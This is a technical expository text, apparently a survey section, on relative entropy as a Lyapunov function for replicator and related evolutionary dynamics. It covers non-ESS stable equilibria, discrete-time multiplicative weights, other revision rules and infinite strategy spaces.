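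They also say that the third definition covers some mixed equilibria of games without interactions inside a population, such as that of the Battle of the Sexes. These equilibria satisfy a weaker condition, in which one population must gain whenever the other loses, but both advantages may be zero. Solutions circle around the centre of Matching Pennies, which also satisfies this condition.

Another of their examples shows why requiring an advantage in both populations is too strict. Let x and y be the shares of the strategies that a pure equilibrium doesn't use. The advantages are x(2x + y) in the first population and y(y − x) in the second. The second is negative when x > y > 0, so H_2 can rise. But the advantages sum to 2x² + y², so H_1 + H_2 falls at every nearby state.

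Dubey and colleagues conjecture that, with nonlinear payoffs, an interior Cressman ESS of two populations is always asymptotically stable. They tested a three-player game in which a parameter μ sets the strength of interactions within each population. For small μ, they found no weight that made the weighted sum positive at every point of a grid covering all states, although the equilibrium was stable in every case they checked. Local stability only requires the sum to be positive near the equilibrium. There, for small μ, the advantages are approximately −5ab + 4μa² and 7ab + 4μb², where a and b are the deviations from equilibrium. A weight close to 5/7 cancels the mixed terms and leaves a positive sum, so weighted relative entropy proves local stability in this game.

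### A stable equilibrium that is not an ESS

Even within one population, an equilibrium can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker gave an example in 1978, and Zeeman gave another in 1980. The following version of Rock-Paper-Scissors has unequal stakes:

(0, −1, 3)
(0.5, 0, −1)
(−1, 2, 0).

Every loss gives a payoff of −1. A win gives 3 for Rock against Scissors, 2 for Scissors against Paper, and only 0.5 for Paper against Rock. The only Nash equilibrium is x* = (9/17, 11/34, 5/34), or about (0.529, 0.324, 0.147), where every strategy has a payoff of 2/17.

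Since payoffs are linear and x* is interior, H changes at the rate z'Az, where z = x − x*. Shifting a share ε of the population from Paper to Rock gives z = ε(1, −1, 0) and z'Az = 0.5ε². At (0.629, 0.224, 0.147), where ε = 0.1, H rises at a rate of 0.005. The rate is positive for any ε > 0, so H also rises at states arbitrarily close to x*, and x* isn't an ESS.

The eigenvalues at x* are nevertheless −1/17 ± 0.65i, so nearby solutions spiral into x*. Each turn takes about 9.6 units of time. H rises during part of each turn but falls by more during the rest. Close to x*, it falls by about two thirds over a full turn.

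The equilibrium would not survive in the setting for which Maynard Smith and Price devised their condition. Suppose everyone plays the mixed strategy x*, and a share m of mutants plays x* + z instead. In a game with linear payoffs,

dm/dt = m²(1 − m) z'Az.

If z points from Paper to Rock, the mutants take over, however few they are at first. In a population of pure strategists, Scissors is also present and its share can change, which brings the state back.

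Hofbauer and Sigmund credit Cressman with the theorem that a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is stable in every population of mixed strategies that can produce it on average. By this theorem, that requirement is the exact difference between evolutionary and dynamic stability. *A dynamical characterization of evolutionarily stable states* (1993) also starts from the gap between the two, and closes it by studying "derived games" built on the rest points of the original game.

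### Rescaling the shares

The eigenvalues prove only that x* attracts nearby states. A change of variables shows that it attracts the whole interior, and relative entropy again supplies the proof. The previous use of this device was for the four-member hypercycle with unequal rates. Choose positive constants c_i and let

y_i = c_i x_i / S, where S = Σ c_j x_j.

The ratio y_i/y_j is a constant times x_i/x_j, so its logarithm changes at the same rate, (Ax)_i − (Ax)_j. Since x_j = S y_j/c_j, the payoff vector Ax equals S By, where B is the matrix A with each column j divided by c_j. Hence

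dy_i/dt = S y_i ((By)_i − y'By).

This is the replicator dynamic for the matrix B with its velocity multiplied by S. Since S lies between the smallest and the largest c_i, it changes the timing of a solution but not its path or its limit.

For the game above, multiply the columns by 1/c = (1, 0.3, 0.4). The new matrix has the rows

(0, −0.3, 1.2)
(0.5, 0, −0.4)
(−1, 0.6, 0).

The payoffs that any two different strategies earn against each other now add up to 0.2, so, as in good Rock-Paper-Scissors, z'Bz = −0.1 Σ z_i² for every z whose entries sum to zero. The rescaled game is therefore strictly stable. Its equilibrium y* is about (0.268, 0.546, 0.186), and relative entropy from y* to y falls at the rate 0.1 S Σ (y_i − y*_i)². So y converges to y* from every interior state. Therefore x converges to x*, and x* is globally asymptotically stable.

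In the original variables, the function that falls is

Σ y*_i log(x*_i / x_i) + log(S(x) / S(x*)).

It differs from H in that its logarithms have the weights y*_i instead of x*_i, and it has an extra term for the change in S. At (0.629, 0.224, 0.147), H rises at a rate of 0.005, while this function falls at a rate of 0.004.

### The determinant criterion

The multipliers (1, 0.3, 0.4) come from a formula that works for every game of this type. Let w_j be the gain from beating strategy j and l_j the loss from being beaten by it, all positive. The payoff matrix is

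(0, −l_2, w_3)
(w_1, 0, −l_3)
(−l_1, w_2, 0),

and its determinant is D = w_1w_2w_3 − l_1l_2l_3, the product of the gains minus the product of the losses. Multiply the three columns by

m_1 = w_2w_3 + l_2w_3 + l_2l_3
m_2 = w_3w_1 + l_3w_1 + l_3l_1
m_3 = w_1w_2 + l_1w_2 + l_1l_2.

The payoffs of the first two strategies against each other now add up to m_1w_1 − m_2l_2, which equals D when multiplied out. The payoffs for each of the other two pairs also add up to D, so z'Bz = −½D Σ z_i². In the example, the multipliers are 10, 3 and 4, and D = 3 − 1 = 2.

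The sign of the determinant D therefore determines the long-run behaviour. If D is positive, relative entropy in the rescaled shares falls and every interior solution converges to the equilibrium. If D is zero, relative entropy is constant and solutions follow closed loops. If D is negative, relative entropy rises and every interior solution except the one at rest approaches the boundary. Hofbauer and Sigmund state this as a theorem of Zeeman's, along with another equivalent condition for stability, that the average payoff at the equilibrium is positive. In the example that average is 2/17.

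No choice of multipliers can change the outcome. Each column contains one gain and one loss, so rescaling the columns multiplies both products by the same factor.

The ESS condition is stricter and requires, among other things, that the winner gain more than the loser loses in every pairing. Paper against Rock violates this, since Paper gains 0.5 and Rock loses 1. The determinant criterion compares only the product of the gains with the product of the losses, so large gains in the other pairings can make up for a small gain in one.

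### A stable equilibrium beyond rescaling

Rescaling doesn't cover every stable equilibrium. Sandholm describes Zeeman's 1980 example, which has the payoff matrix

(0, 6, −4)
(−3, 0, 5)
(−1, 3, 0).

The centre is a Nash equilibrium with eigenvalues −1/3 ± i√2/3, so it is asymptotically stable. But it is not an ESS, because it would then attract the whole interior, and the corner where everyone uses strategy 1 is an ESS that attracts nearby solutions. Near the centre, H rises at states reached by moving some of the population from strategy 3 to strategy 1, since z'Az = 5 for z = (1, 0, −1).

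For the same reason, no positive multipliers can make this game strictly stable. If any did, every interior solution would converge to the centre, including those that start near the corner.

A Lyapunov function for the centre must therefore be a local one, and the linear approximation provides it. Let a and b be the amounts by which the shares of strategies 1 and 2 exceed one third. Under the linear approximation, the function

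19a² + 40ab + 22b²

is positive except at the centre and falls at exactly two thirds of its own value per unit of time. Close enough to the centre, the nonlinear terms are too small to reverse this, so it also falls along solutions of the replicator dynamic itself.

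## Discrete time and other evolutionary dynamics

Under the replicator dynamic, relative entropy H falls at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of the equilibrium mixture. This holds because the factor x_i in the equation exactly cancels the 1/x_i from the derivative of the logarithm. If the population moves in discrete steps, the cancellation leaves a positive remainder in the change in H. If people revise their strategies by a different rule, H may rise even in a strictly stable game, and a proof of convergence then needs a different Lyapunov function.

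### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, is a discrete version of the replicator dynamic from learning theory. In each step it multiplies the share x_i by exp(ηF_i(x)) and then divides all shares by their sum. The constant η > 0 is the step size. If x⁺ is the new state, then

H(x⁺) − H(x) = Σ x*_i log(x_i / x⁺_i)
= −η x*'F(x) + log Σ x_j exp(ηF_j(x))
= −η (x* − x)'F(x) + log Σ x_j exp(η(F_j(x) − x'F(x))).

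The first term is η times the continuous-time rate of change. The second is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least the average of the exponents, which is zero, and it equals zero only if all strategies in use earn the same payoff. For small η, it is about ½η² times the variance of payoffs across the population.

In a null stable game with an interior equilibrium, the first term is zero, so H rises at every step unless the population is at an equilibrium. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the payoffs are (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3), with an average of zero and a variance of 0.108. With η = 0.1, H rises by about 0.00054 in one step. Near the centre, H grows by a fraction η²/3 per step, so at this step size it doubles in about 208 steps. If η is halved, doubling takes four times as many steps, but H still doubles for any positive step size.

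### Zero-sum games in discrete time

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a lower bound on the growth of H for two players and concluded that the players move away from an interior equilibrium. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently bounded the growth from both sides for networks of players. Cheung sums the players' relative entropies, each divided by that player's step size η_k. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and no step size exceeds ¼, this sum rises at each step by at least ¼ Σ V_k/η_k and at most Σ V_k/η_k, where V_k is the variance of exp(η_k × payoff) across player k's strategies.

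It follows that the players approach the boundary from every interior state that isn't an equilibrium. The proof reverses the convergence argument for a GESS. If H stayed bounded, the players would remain in a compact interior set that contains no equilibrium. The variances would have a positive minimum on this set, so H would rise by at least a fixed amount per step, a contradiction. The theorem covers the case where both populations always have the same state, so it also applies to standard Rock-Paper-Scissors within one population.

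The players need not settle near one corner. Cheung shows that in two-player games with a unique interior equilibrium and small steps, at least two strategies become arbitrarily rare infinitely often and return above a fixed level infinitely often.

The growth of H slows near the boundary. *Hedging in games* (2020) proves that in Matching Pennies, H is at least of order η√T after T steps of fixed size η. A rough calculation explains this rate. When H is large, one turn around the equilibrium takes about H/η steps, and payoffs vary much within a population only while its members are switching from one strategy to the other. Each turn therefore adds order η to H, so H grows by about η²/H per step and is of order η√T after T steps.

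*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) shows that players' strategies still diverge from the set of equilibria when the players draw a strategy at random in every round and update on the resulting payoffs.

Akin and Losert compared discrete and continuous time in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games* (1984). They argued that a model with conserved quantities is appropriate only if conservation is essential to the theory, rather than an accident of the model's setup. By this standard, the closed loops of the replicator dynamic are poor evidence that a population with separate generations would cycle in the same way.

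### Step sizes that preserve convergence

If x* is a GESS, the first term of the change in H is negative and can outweigh the second. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, bounds the second term by η²R²/8, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs among the strategies in use. So H falls whenever

η < 8 (x* − x)'F(x) / R².

For an interior ESS of a game with a payoff matrix, both the advantage of x* and R² grow with the square of the distance from x*. Their ratio depends only on direction and has a positive minimum, so every interior solution converges if the constant step η is small enough. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 3 and l = 2, this guarantees convergence for η below 0.105. By the linear approximation, the centre becomes unstable once η exceeds 3/19, or about 0.158.

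With nonlinear payoffs, there may be no constant step size small enough to preserve stability. Suppose strategy i earns its payoff in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors minus |x − x*|²(x_i − 1/3). This game is strictly stable. The advantage of the centre is |x − x*|⁴, but near the centre the variance of payoffs is approximately |x − x*|². H therefore rises when |x − x*|² is less than about η/2, so the centre repels nearby solutions for every η > 0, although it is globally asymptotically stable in continuous time.

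Games in which H falls only weakly can also lose convergence in discrete time. The centre of the four-member hypercycle has eigenvalues ±i/4 in continuous time. Multiplicative weights turns these into 1 ± iη/4, which have absolute value greater than one, so the centre is unstable for every step size.

Steps that shrink over time avoid the problem for a GESS. If the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with η = 1/t at step t, the second terms can raise H by only a finite amount in total, so H must approach a limit. This limit is zero, because if it were positive, the advantage of x* would eventually stay above some positive constant and the first terms would reduce H by an infinite amount.

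### The discrete replicator dynamic

Biologists usually use a different discrete version,

x⁺_i = x_i (1 + ηF_i(x)) / (1 + η x'F(x)),

in which individuals survive from one step to the next and add offspring in proportion to their payoff. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, studied how small the step must be. For a game with a payoff matrix whose entries lie between 0 and 1, the step size condition simplifies to

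η(1 + η) < 4 (x* − x)'F(x) / R².

If each step satisfies this inequality, H falls and an ESS is asymptotically stable.

Franz Weissing stated in 1991 that a small constant step is enough for an interior ESS, but he never published a proof. Avramopoulos left the question open because the permitted step appeared to shrink to zero near equilibrium. Weissing's statement is correct because, for an interior ESS, the ratio on the right again depends only on direction, so the permitted step doesn't shrink to zero.

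Avramopoulos also proposes a rule that doesn't require knowing x*. It repeatedly halves the step until a test based on current payoffs succeeds. In a single population the test never succeeds, because it would require the variance of payoffs to exceed a quarter of R², and the variance can't be larger than that. Some state-dependent step always works, but this procedure doesn't find it.

The earlier paper on monotropic games, in which Avramopoulos treats games whose unique equilibrium is a GNSS, contains a more serious error. Avramopoulos states there that H falls under the discrete replicator dynamic for every permitted step size, even in zero-sum games. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with η = 0.1, H rises by about 0.00062. In the proof, Avramopoulos concludes that if a weighted average of positive numbers is at least one, the average of their reciprocals is below one.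 By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of these averages is at least one, so the conclusion fails when the first average equals one, as in this example.

Josef Hofbauer found the exact condition for Rock-Paper-Scissors in 1984. If a win, a draw and a loss multiply an individual's numbers by W, D and L, every interior solution converges to the centre when WL > D². If WL = D², solutions stay on closed curves, and if WL < D², they approach the boundary. With W = 1 + ηw, D = 1 and L = 1 − ηl, convergence requires

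η < (w − l)/(wl),

which is 1/6 for w = 3 and l = 2.

The Lyapunov function for this result is H(x) + (1/3) log(1 + η x'F(x)). H alone isn't enough, because it can increase along a solution that converges. With η = 0.16, for example, a step from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) raises H by 0.00019 but lowers the sum by about 0.0004.

### Three versions with the same limit

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three discrete models that all approach the replicator dynamic as the step size goes to zero. They are the biological model above, multiplicative weights, and imitation, for which

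x⁺_i = x_i (1 + η(F_i(x) − x'F(x))).

The comparison uses congestion games with two strategies, in which a strategy earns less as more people use it. The replicator dynamic converges in all of these games. The biological model also converges for every step size, but multiplicative weights becomes unstable when the step is large enough. Above a higher threshold it is usually chaotic, meaning that uncountably many solutions repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and separate again. Imitation can converge, lose stability or become chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies.

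In a simple example, each of two strategies earns one minus its own share, so the equilibrium is an even split. In the linear approximation, one step multiplies a small deviation by 1/(1 + η/2) in the biological model and by 1 − η/2 in the other two. When η exceeds 4, the population in those two models overshoots the equilibrium by more than the original deviation. The biological model avoids this because the ratio of the two strategies' growth factors approaches the ratio of their payoffs as η increases. Under multiplicative weights, the ratio of growth factors grows exponentially with η.

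The paper on monotropic games gives an example of chaos with two roads, whose delays are x_1 and 10x_2. At equilibrium, ten elevenths of drivers take the first road, and this equilibrium is stable under multiplicative weights only for η up to 2.2. With η = 5, the first road's share can cycle through 73%, 99.998% and 99.7%. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a cycle of length three in a system with one variable implies chaos.

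### Periodic orbits

In the imitation model with equal strategies and η = 5, nearby solutions approach a cycle in which each strategy's share alternates between about 27.6% and 72.4%. The even split is still an ESS, so an ESS can be unstable in discrete time even with only two strategies.

Bhattacharjee, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics*, ask what relative entropy implies about such games. With the step size included in the payoffs, Jensen's inequality gives

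H(x⁺) − H(x) ≥ −log(1 + (x* − x)'F(x)).

If H falls from every state near x*, then x* has a payoff advantage at those states, so it is an ESS. The converse fails because the inequality only bounds the change in H from below.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then extend the ESS condition to periodic orbits by comparing total payoffs over a whole period. An "information stable orbit" earns more in total against a nearby sequence of states than those states earn against themselves. Unlike an earlier definition, this condition does not weight each payoff by the probability that two random members of the population use different strategies. They use analytical arguments and simulations to connect the condition with the stability of periodic orbits, mainly in games with two strategies.

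### Six dynamics and their Lyapunov functions

Even in continuous time, H works for the replicator dynamic but not for most other dynamics. Hofbauer and Sandholm list the functions used to prove convergence in stable games for six dynamics. In the table, [a]₊ equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise.

| Dynamic | How people revise | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | adopt strategies that earn more than the average | ½ Σ [F_i − x'F]₊² |
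| Best response | adopt a currently best strategy | max F_i − x'F |
| Logit | choose best responses with random errors, controlled by τ | τ log Σ exp((F_i − x'F)/τ) + τ Σ x_i log x_i |
| Smith | adopt strategies that earn more than their own | ½ Σ_i Σ_j x_i [F_j − F_i]₊² |
| Replicator | imitate people who earn more | Σ x*_i log(x*_i / x_i) |
| Projection | move as directly as possible towards higher payoffs | Σ (x_i − x*_i)² |

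The first four functions depend on current payoffs. If the payoffs are differentiable, these functions decrease until the population reaches a rest point, even in null stable games. The squared distance for the projection dynamic depends on x* instead. Like H, it stays constant along interior solutions of null stable games with an interior equilibrium.

The logit function is a form of relative entropy, τ Σ x_i log(x_i / L_i(x)), where L(x) is the mixture people would choose in response to current payoffs. But its arguments are in the reverse order, and the reference state L(x) changes with the population state.

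In a potential game, the potential f rises under any dynamic that always moves at an acute angle to the payoff vector, because df/dt = F(x)'dx/dt is then positive. In a stable game, the population may move away from equilibrium under such a dynamic. The payoff vector makes an acute or right angle with the direction of equilibrium, and the direction of motion makes an acute angle with the payoff vector, but the angle between the direction of motion and the direction of equilibrium can still exceed 90 degrees.

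In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), for example, Paper is the best strategy. Under the best response dynamic, everyone who reconsiders therefore switches to Paper, although its share already exceeds one third. H rises at a rate of 0.17, while the best response function, which equals 0.4, falls at a rate of 0.4.

### Integrability and cycling

The functions for the best response, Brown-von Neumann-Nash and logit dynamics are constructed in the same way. Suppose the rate τ_i at which people adopt strategy i depends only on the excess payoffs, meaning each strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. The revision rule is integrable if the rates τ_i are the partial derivatives of a single function γ. This always holds if each τ_i depends only on the excess payoff of strategy i.

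For smooth rules, Hofbauer and Sandholm evaluate γ at the current excess payoffs and obtain

dγ/dt = (dx/dt)'DF(x)(dx/dt) − (Σ τ_i) F(x)'(dx/dt).

The first term is at most zero by the derivative test for stable games. If the population moves towards higher payoffs, the second term is negative away from equilibrium, so γ falls. This proof uses only how payoffs change along the direction of motion, whereas the proof for relative entropy compares payoffs at x and x*.

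Hofbauer and Sandholm produced cycles in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with a dynamic that isn't integrable. It is the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, except that the rate of adopting a strategy is multiplied by ε² if the strategy it beats has an excess payoff above a small number ε. People therefore keep switching to Paper after Scissors has begun to earn more than the average, and hardly anyone adopts Scissors until Paper's payoff has almost fallen to the average. The population gets close to the Paper corner before it turns, and the same happens at the other corners.

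Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Online Appendix to "Stable Games and their Dynamics"*, prove that some solutions approach periodic orbits in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors if ε is less than 0.1094. As ε goes to zero, the region around the centre that the proof doesn't cover shrinks to a point. They also plot solutions for the good version with w = 3, l = 2 and ε = 0.1, and most of these approach a periodic orbit. This game is strictly stable, so the cycling comes from the revision rule, though the evidence for it is numerical.

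Integrability prevents this bias on average. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the payoff vector at each point on a circle around the centre is tangent to the circle. As the state goes around the circle, the payoffs trace a loop, and if the rule is integrable, the integral of the adoption rates along that loop is zero. The mixture people are switching to therefore has an average displacement of zero from the centre, measured in the direction of the current state. Since the population moves towards that mixture, it moves inward on average.

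The Smith dynamic needs a related condition, because people compare other strategies with their own instead of with the average. Its Lyapunov function works if the rate of switching to strategy j depends only on j and on the difference between its payoff and that of the current strategy. Without this condition, people might abandon a good strategy faster than a bad one.

### Other rules of imitation

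Hofbauer and Sandholm remark that the convergence results for the replicator and projection dynamics don't seem robust to changes in the revision rule. The entropy proof can fail after a small change to the imitation rule. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 3 and l = 2, suppose users of Rock and Paper copy each other twice as readily as other pairs for the same payoff difference. The centre is still the only interior rest point, but at (0.333, 0.433, 0.233), H rises at a rate of 0.013 under the new rule, whereas it falls at 0.010 under the replicator dynamic.

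In this example relative entropy is no longer a Lyapunov function, but the centre is still asymptotically stable because its eigenvalues have real part −2/9.

Fryer's incentive dynamics make the requirement explicit for a large family of rules. They have the form

dx_i/dt = φ_i(x) − x_i Σ φ_j(x),

where the incentive φ_i describes how strongly people move to strategy i. The replicator dynamic has φ_i = x_i F_i(x). Differentiating H gives

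dH/dt = −Σ x*_i φ_i(x)/x_i + Σ φ_i(x).

So H falls near x* exactly when Σ x*_i φ_i(x)/x_i is greater than Σ φ_i(x) at every nearby state other than x*. This inequality defines an incentive stable state, and for the replicator dynamic it reduces to the ESS inequality. For other incentives, a payoff condition such as stability of the game doesn't imply the inequality. Under the best response dynamic, H falls only when the best strategy is rarer than at equilibrium.

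### Other geometries

Harper's generalisation changes the measure of distance along with the dynamic. Let σ be a positive function and consider

dx_i/dt = σ(x_i) (F_i(x) − F̄(x)), where F̄ = Σ σ(x_j)F_j / Σ σ(x_j).

The choice σ(u) = u gives the replicator dynamic, and σ(u) = 1 gives the projection dynamic in the interior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the matching "escort divergence", which one can write as

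D(x) = Σ ∫ (ℓ(v) − ℓ(x_i)) dv,

where v runs from x_i to x*_i and the derivative of ℓ(u) is 1/σ(u). For the replicator dynamic ℓ is the logarithm and D is relative entropy. For the projection dynamic D is half the squared distance.

The derivative of D with respect to x_i is −(x*_i − x_i)/σ(x_i), so the factor σ(x_i) cancels just as x_i did before. At every interior state,

dD/dt = −(x* − x)'F(x),

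whatever the function σ. With w = 3 and l = 2, all these divergences fall at the same rate of 0.0633 at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), each under its own dynamic. The payoff inequality is therefore common to the whole family, and only the measure of distance changes.

If σ(u) = u^q, then q must be at least one for the divergence to go to infinity as a strategy used in x* disappears. For smaller q, which includes the case of the projection dynamic, a strategy can vanish in finite time, so the dynamic needs a separate rule for the faces of the simplex.

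Relative entropy also works for some learning rules with exploration. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) studies Q-learning, in which players estimate the value of each strategy but continue to try inferior ones. It uses weighted relative entropy to prove convergence in networks of rescaled zero-sum games if every player explores at a positive rate. Exploration acts like the earlier bonus −τ log x_i for rare strategies, so the solution approaches an adjusted equilibrium rather than the original one.

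### Delayed payoffs, passivity and anticipation

The derivative identity remains useful when people respond to payoffs p(t) that differ from the current F(x). Under the replicator dynamic it then becomes

dH/dt = (x − x*)'p(t).

Control engineers call this property passivity. They treat H as stored energy, which can't grow faster than the input p supplies energy. Replacing x* with a single strategy in this identity gives the earlier bound on regret. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* develops this connection between passivity and bounded regret.

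In a stable game, the supply of energy is never positive when people respond to current payoffs, but delay can make it positive. Suppose people playing Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 3 and l = 2 respond to payoffs from T time units ago. In the linear approximation, the centre becomes unstable when T exceeds about 0.079, which is less than 2% of the time one turn around the centre takes. If people instead respond to an average of past payoffs with exponentially declining weights, the centre becomes unstable when the mean age of the payoffs exceeds 0.08.

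Such averaging is harmless if the payoff matrix A is symmetric, the game is strictly stable and x* is in the interior. Let q be the difference between the averaged payoffs and their equilibrium values, with its own mean subtracted so that its entries sum to zero. Let B be the inverse of −A on vectors of this kind, after removing the mean from their images. If the averages adjust at the rate λ, then

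d/dt [H + q'Bq/(2λ)] = −q'Bq.

The right-hand side is zero whenever q = 0, even if the population is away from equilibrium. But q can stay at zero along a solution only if current payoffs also stay equal, which happens only at x*. By LaSalle's principle, every interior solution therefore converges to x*. This calculation requires the symmetry, which also appears in the global result of Abdelraouf and colleagues for filtered payoffs.

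Another way to respond to past payoffs in discrete time is to add momentum, so that each change in log x_i, before normalisation, includes a fraction β of the previous change. If payoffs vary slowly, this speeds up the motion by a factor of about 1/(1 − β). *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* uses relative entropy and squared distance to show that momentum can speed up convergence to an ESS. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, however, momentum of this form strengthens the outward drift. With η = 0.1 and β = ½, H near the centre grows by about 3.6% per step, compared with 0.33% without momentum.

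Optimistic multiplicative weights has the opposite effect. It replaces F(x_t) with 2F(x_t) − F(x_(t−1)), treating the latest change in payoffs as a forecast of the next one. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, prove that with this method the strategies themselves converge in zero-sum games, not only their time averages. In their proof, relative entropy falls until the players are close to equilibrium. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with η = 0.1, the correction reverses the drift, and H near the centre shrinks by about 0.33% per step.

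## Infinitely many strategies

The convergence proof for a GESS relies on the population staying in a compact set of states, which exists because the number of strategies is finite. Many games have infinitely many strategies. For example, a firm can produce any quantity, and an animal can wait for any length of time. With a continuum of strategies, the derivative of relative entropy has the same formula, but a decrease in relative entropy implies less about where the population goes.

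### The replicator equation for probability measures

Let S be the set of strategies, for instance an interval. The population state is now a probability measure P, which gives the share P(A) of the population using strategies in the set A. P can have a smooth density, or it can put a positive share on a single strategy, called an atom. If f(s, r) is the payoff to s against r, then strategy s earns F_s(P) = ∫ f(s, r) P(dr). With F̄(P) for the average payoff in the population, the replicator equation is

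dP(A)/dt = ∫_A (F_s(P) − F̄(P)) P(ds) for every set A.

Oechssler and Riedel (2001), in *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces*, proved that this equation has a unique solution for all future time if f is bounded. The payoffs need not be continuous, as in a bargaining game where asking for slightly too much leaves both sides with nothing.

Bomze gives a formula for the density of the population P_t at time t relative to the starting population P_0:

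dP_t/dP_0 (s) = exp ∫_0^t (F_s(P_u) − F̄(P_u)) du.

This is never zero or infinite at a finite time, so no set of strategies appears or disappears. Relative entropy from an equilibrium P* becomes

H(P) = ∫ log(dP*/dP) dP*,

and it is infinite if P* puts a positive share on a set of strategies that nobody uses at P. Taking logarithms in Bomze's formula and averaging over P* gives

H(P_t) = H(P_0) − ∫_0^t (payoff advantage of P* at P_u) du.

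So H still falls at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of the equilibrium mixture, provided that H is finite at the start.

### Where the convergence proof breaks

Suppose the strategies form a circle of length one and P* is the uniform distribution. For m = 1, 2, 3, ..., the population with density 1 + ½ cos(2πms) has m equal ripples. Its relative entropy from P* is about 0.069 for every m.

If the distance between two densities p and q is ∫ |p − q| ds, any two of these rippled populations are at least a quarter apart, so no subsequence converges. The set of states with H ≤ 0.07 is therefore not compact, although it is closed and bounded. LaSalle's proof relies on a solution having limit points, and in this distance a solution may have none.

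A weaker notion of convergence restores compactness. P_n converges weakly to P if the average of every continuous function under P_n converges to its average under P. If S is compact, the set of all probability measures on it is compact under weak convergence. The rippled populations converge weakly to the uniform distribution because the ripples average out. But H is 0.069 for every population in the sequence and zero at the limit, so H is not weakly continuous. The proof then fails at its next step, which uses continuity to show that a Lyapunov function is constant on the limit set.

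Part of the argument still works if S is compact, f is continuous, P* is a GESS and H is finite at the start. The total fall in H can't exceed its starting value, so the payoff advantage of P* has a finite integral over all time. Because payoffs are bounded, the rate at which the advantage changes is also bounded, so the advantage must tend to zero. Unlike H, the advantage is weakly continuous, so it is zero at every weak limit point of the population. P* is the only state where the advantage is zero, so the population converges weakly to P*. The argument doesn't show that H tends to zero.

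A. J. Shaiju and Pierre Bernhard proved a general theorem of this kind in 2009. Oechssler and Riedel had already found the same restriction in the war of attrition with continuous waiting times, where they proved convergence from every state whose relative entropy from the equilibrium is finite.

### What counts as near equilibrium

With finitely many strategies, the same sequences converge under all the usual measures of distance, but with infinitely many, the choice of measure affects which equilibria are stable.

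The strong distance between P and Q is twice the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) over all sets A. If P and Q have densities p and q, it equals ∫ |p − q| ds. If everyone in one population uses s and everyone in another uses a different strategy r, the strong distance is 2, the maximum, however close s and r are. Oechssler and Riedel argue that this makes evolutionary sense, because everyone would have to mutate to turn one population into the other. In the weak topology, the two populations are close whenever s and r are close.

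Relative entropy belongs with the strong distance, since by Pinsker's inequality a small H implies that P is strongly close to P*.

For an equilibrium at which everyone uses s*, relative entropy is log(1/P({s*})), where P({s*}) is the share of the population using s*. Oechssler and Riedel prove that such an equilibrium is Lyapunov stable in the strong distance if it is uninvadable, meaning that for some fixed ε > 0 it resists every invading group with a share below ε. If payoffs are also continuous and the strategy set is compact, solutions that start close to the equilibrium in the strong distance converge to it weakly. Their proof shows that P({s*}) keeps growing, which is the relative-entropy argument without the logarithm. *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (2016) gives a similar result for equilibria that mix several strategies, again with weak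 convergence from starting points that are close in the strong distance.

A single ε for all invaders is a real restriction. In an example of Oechssler and Riedel's, strategies lie between −1 and 1 and

f(s, r) = −s⁴ + 4sr.

If everyone uses 0, a player who switches to another strategy s earns −s⁴, so 0 is the only best response to itself. In a finite game that would make it an ESS and hence asymptotically stable. Here, however, if a share ε of the population switches to s, they earn 4εs² − s⁴ while the others earn 0, so the newcomers take over whenever s² < 4ε. For instance, a group of 1% using the strategy 0.1 earns 0.0003 more than everyone else and eventually replaces them. If only multiples of h are available, strategy 0 resists invading groups up to a share of h²/4, which tends to 0 as h does.

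### Equilibria at a single strategy

If the population has a smooth density, no single strategy has a positive share. Relative entropy from a single-strategy equilibrium is then infinite at every finite time. The strong distance stays at 2, even though the population may gather ever more closely around the equilibrium.

Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation*, solve a case of this explicitly. Let strategies be real numbers and f(s, r) = −s² + bsr. A population that starts with a normal distribution keeps one, and its mean m and variance C follow

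dm/dt = −(2 − b)Cm, dC/dt = −2C².

Hence C = C_0/(1 + 2C_0t) and m = m_0(1 + 2C_0t)^(−(2−b)/2). If b is less than 2, both tend to zero and the population converges weakly to the state where everyone uses 0.

The payoff advantage of strategy 0 is C + (1 − b)m², which is always positive when b ≤ 1 but can be negative when 1 < b < 2. If b = 1.5 and the mean m and variance C both start at 1, then by t = 49.5 the mean has fallen to 0.32 and the variance to 0.01. Strategy 0 then earns 0.04 less than the average, and the density at 0 has dropped from 0.242 to 0.027. The population is moving toward 0, but strategy 0 itself is becoming rarer because strategies between 0 and the mean do better than either.

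Two stability conditions from biology separate these cases. Strategy 0 is a neighbourhood invader strategy (NIS) if it earns more than s in a population where everyone uses s, for every s near 0. This requires b < 1 for the payoffs above. Strategy 0 is a continuously stable strategy (CSS) if it is a strict equilibrium and, against a nearby s, strategies slightly closer to 0 earn more than s does. This requires only b < 2.

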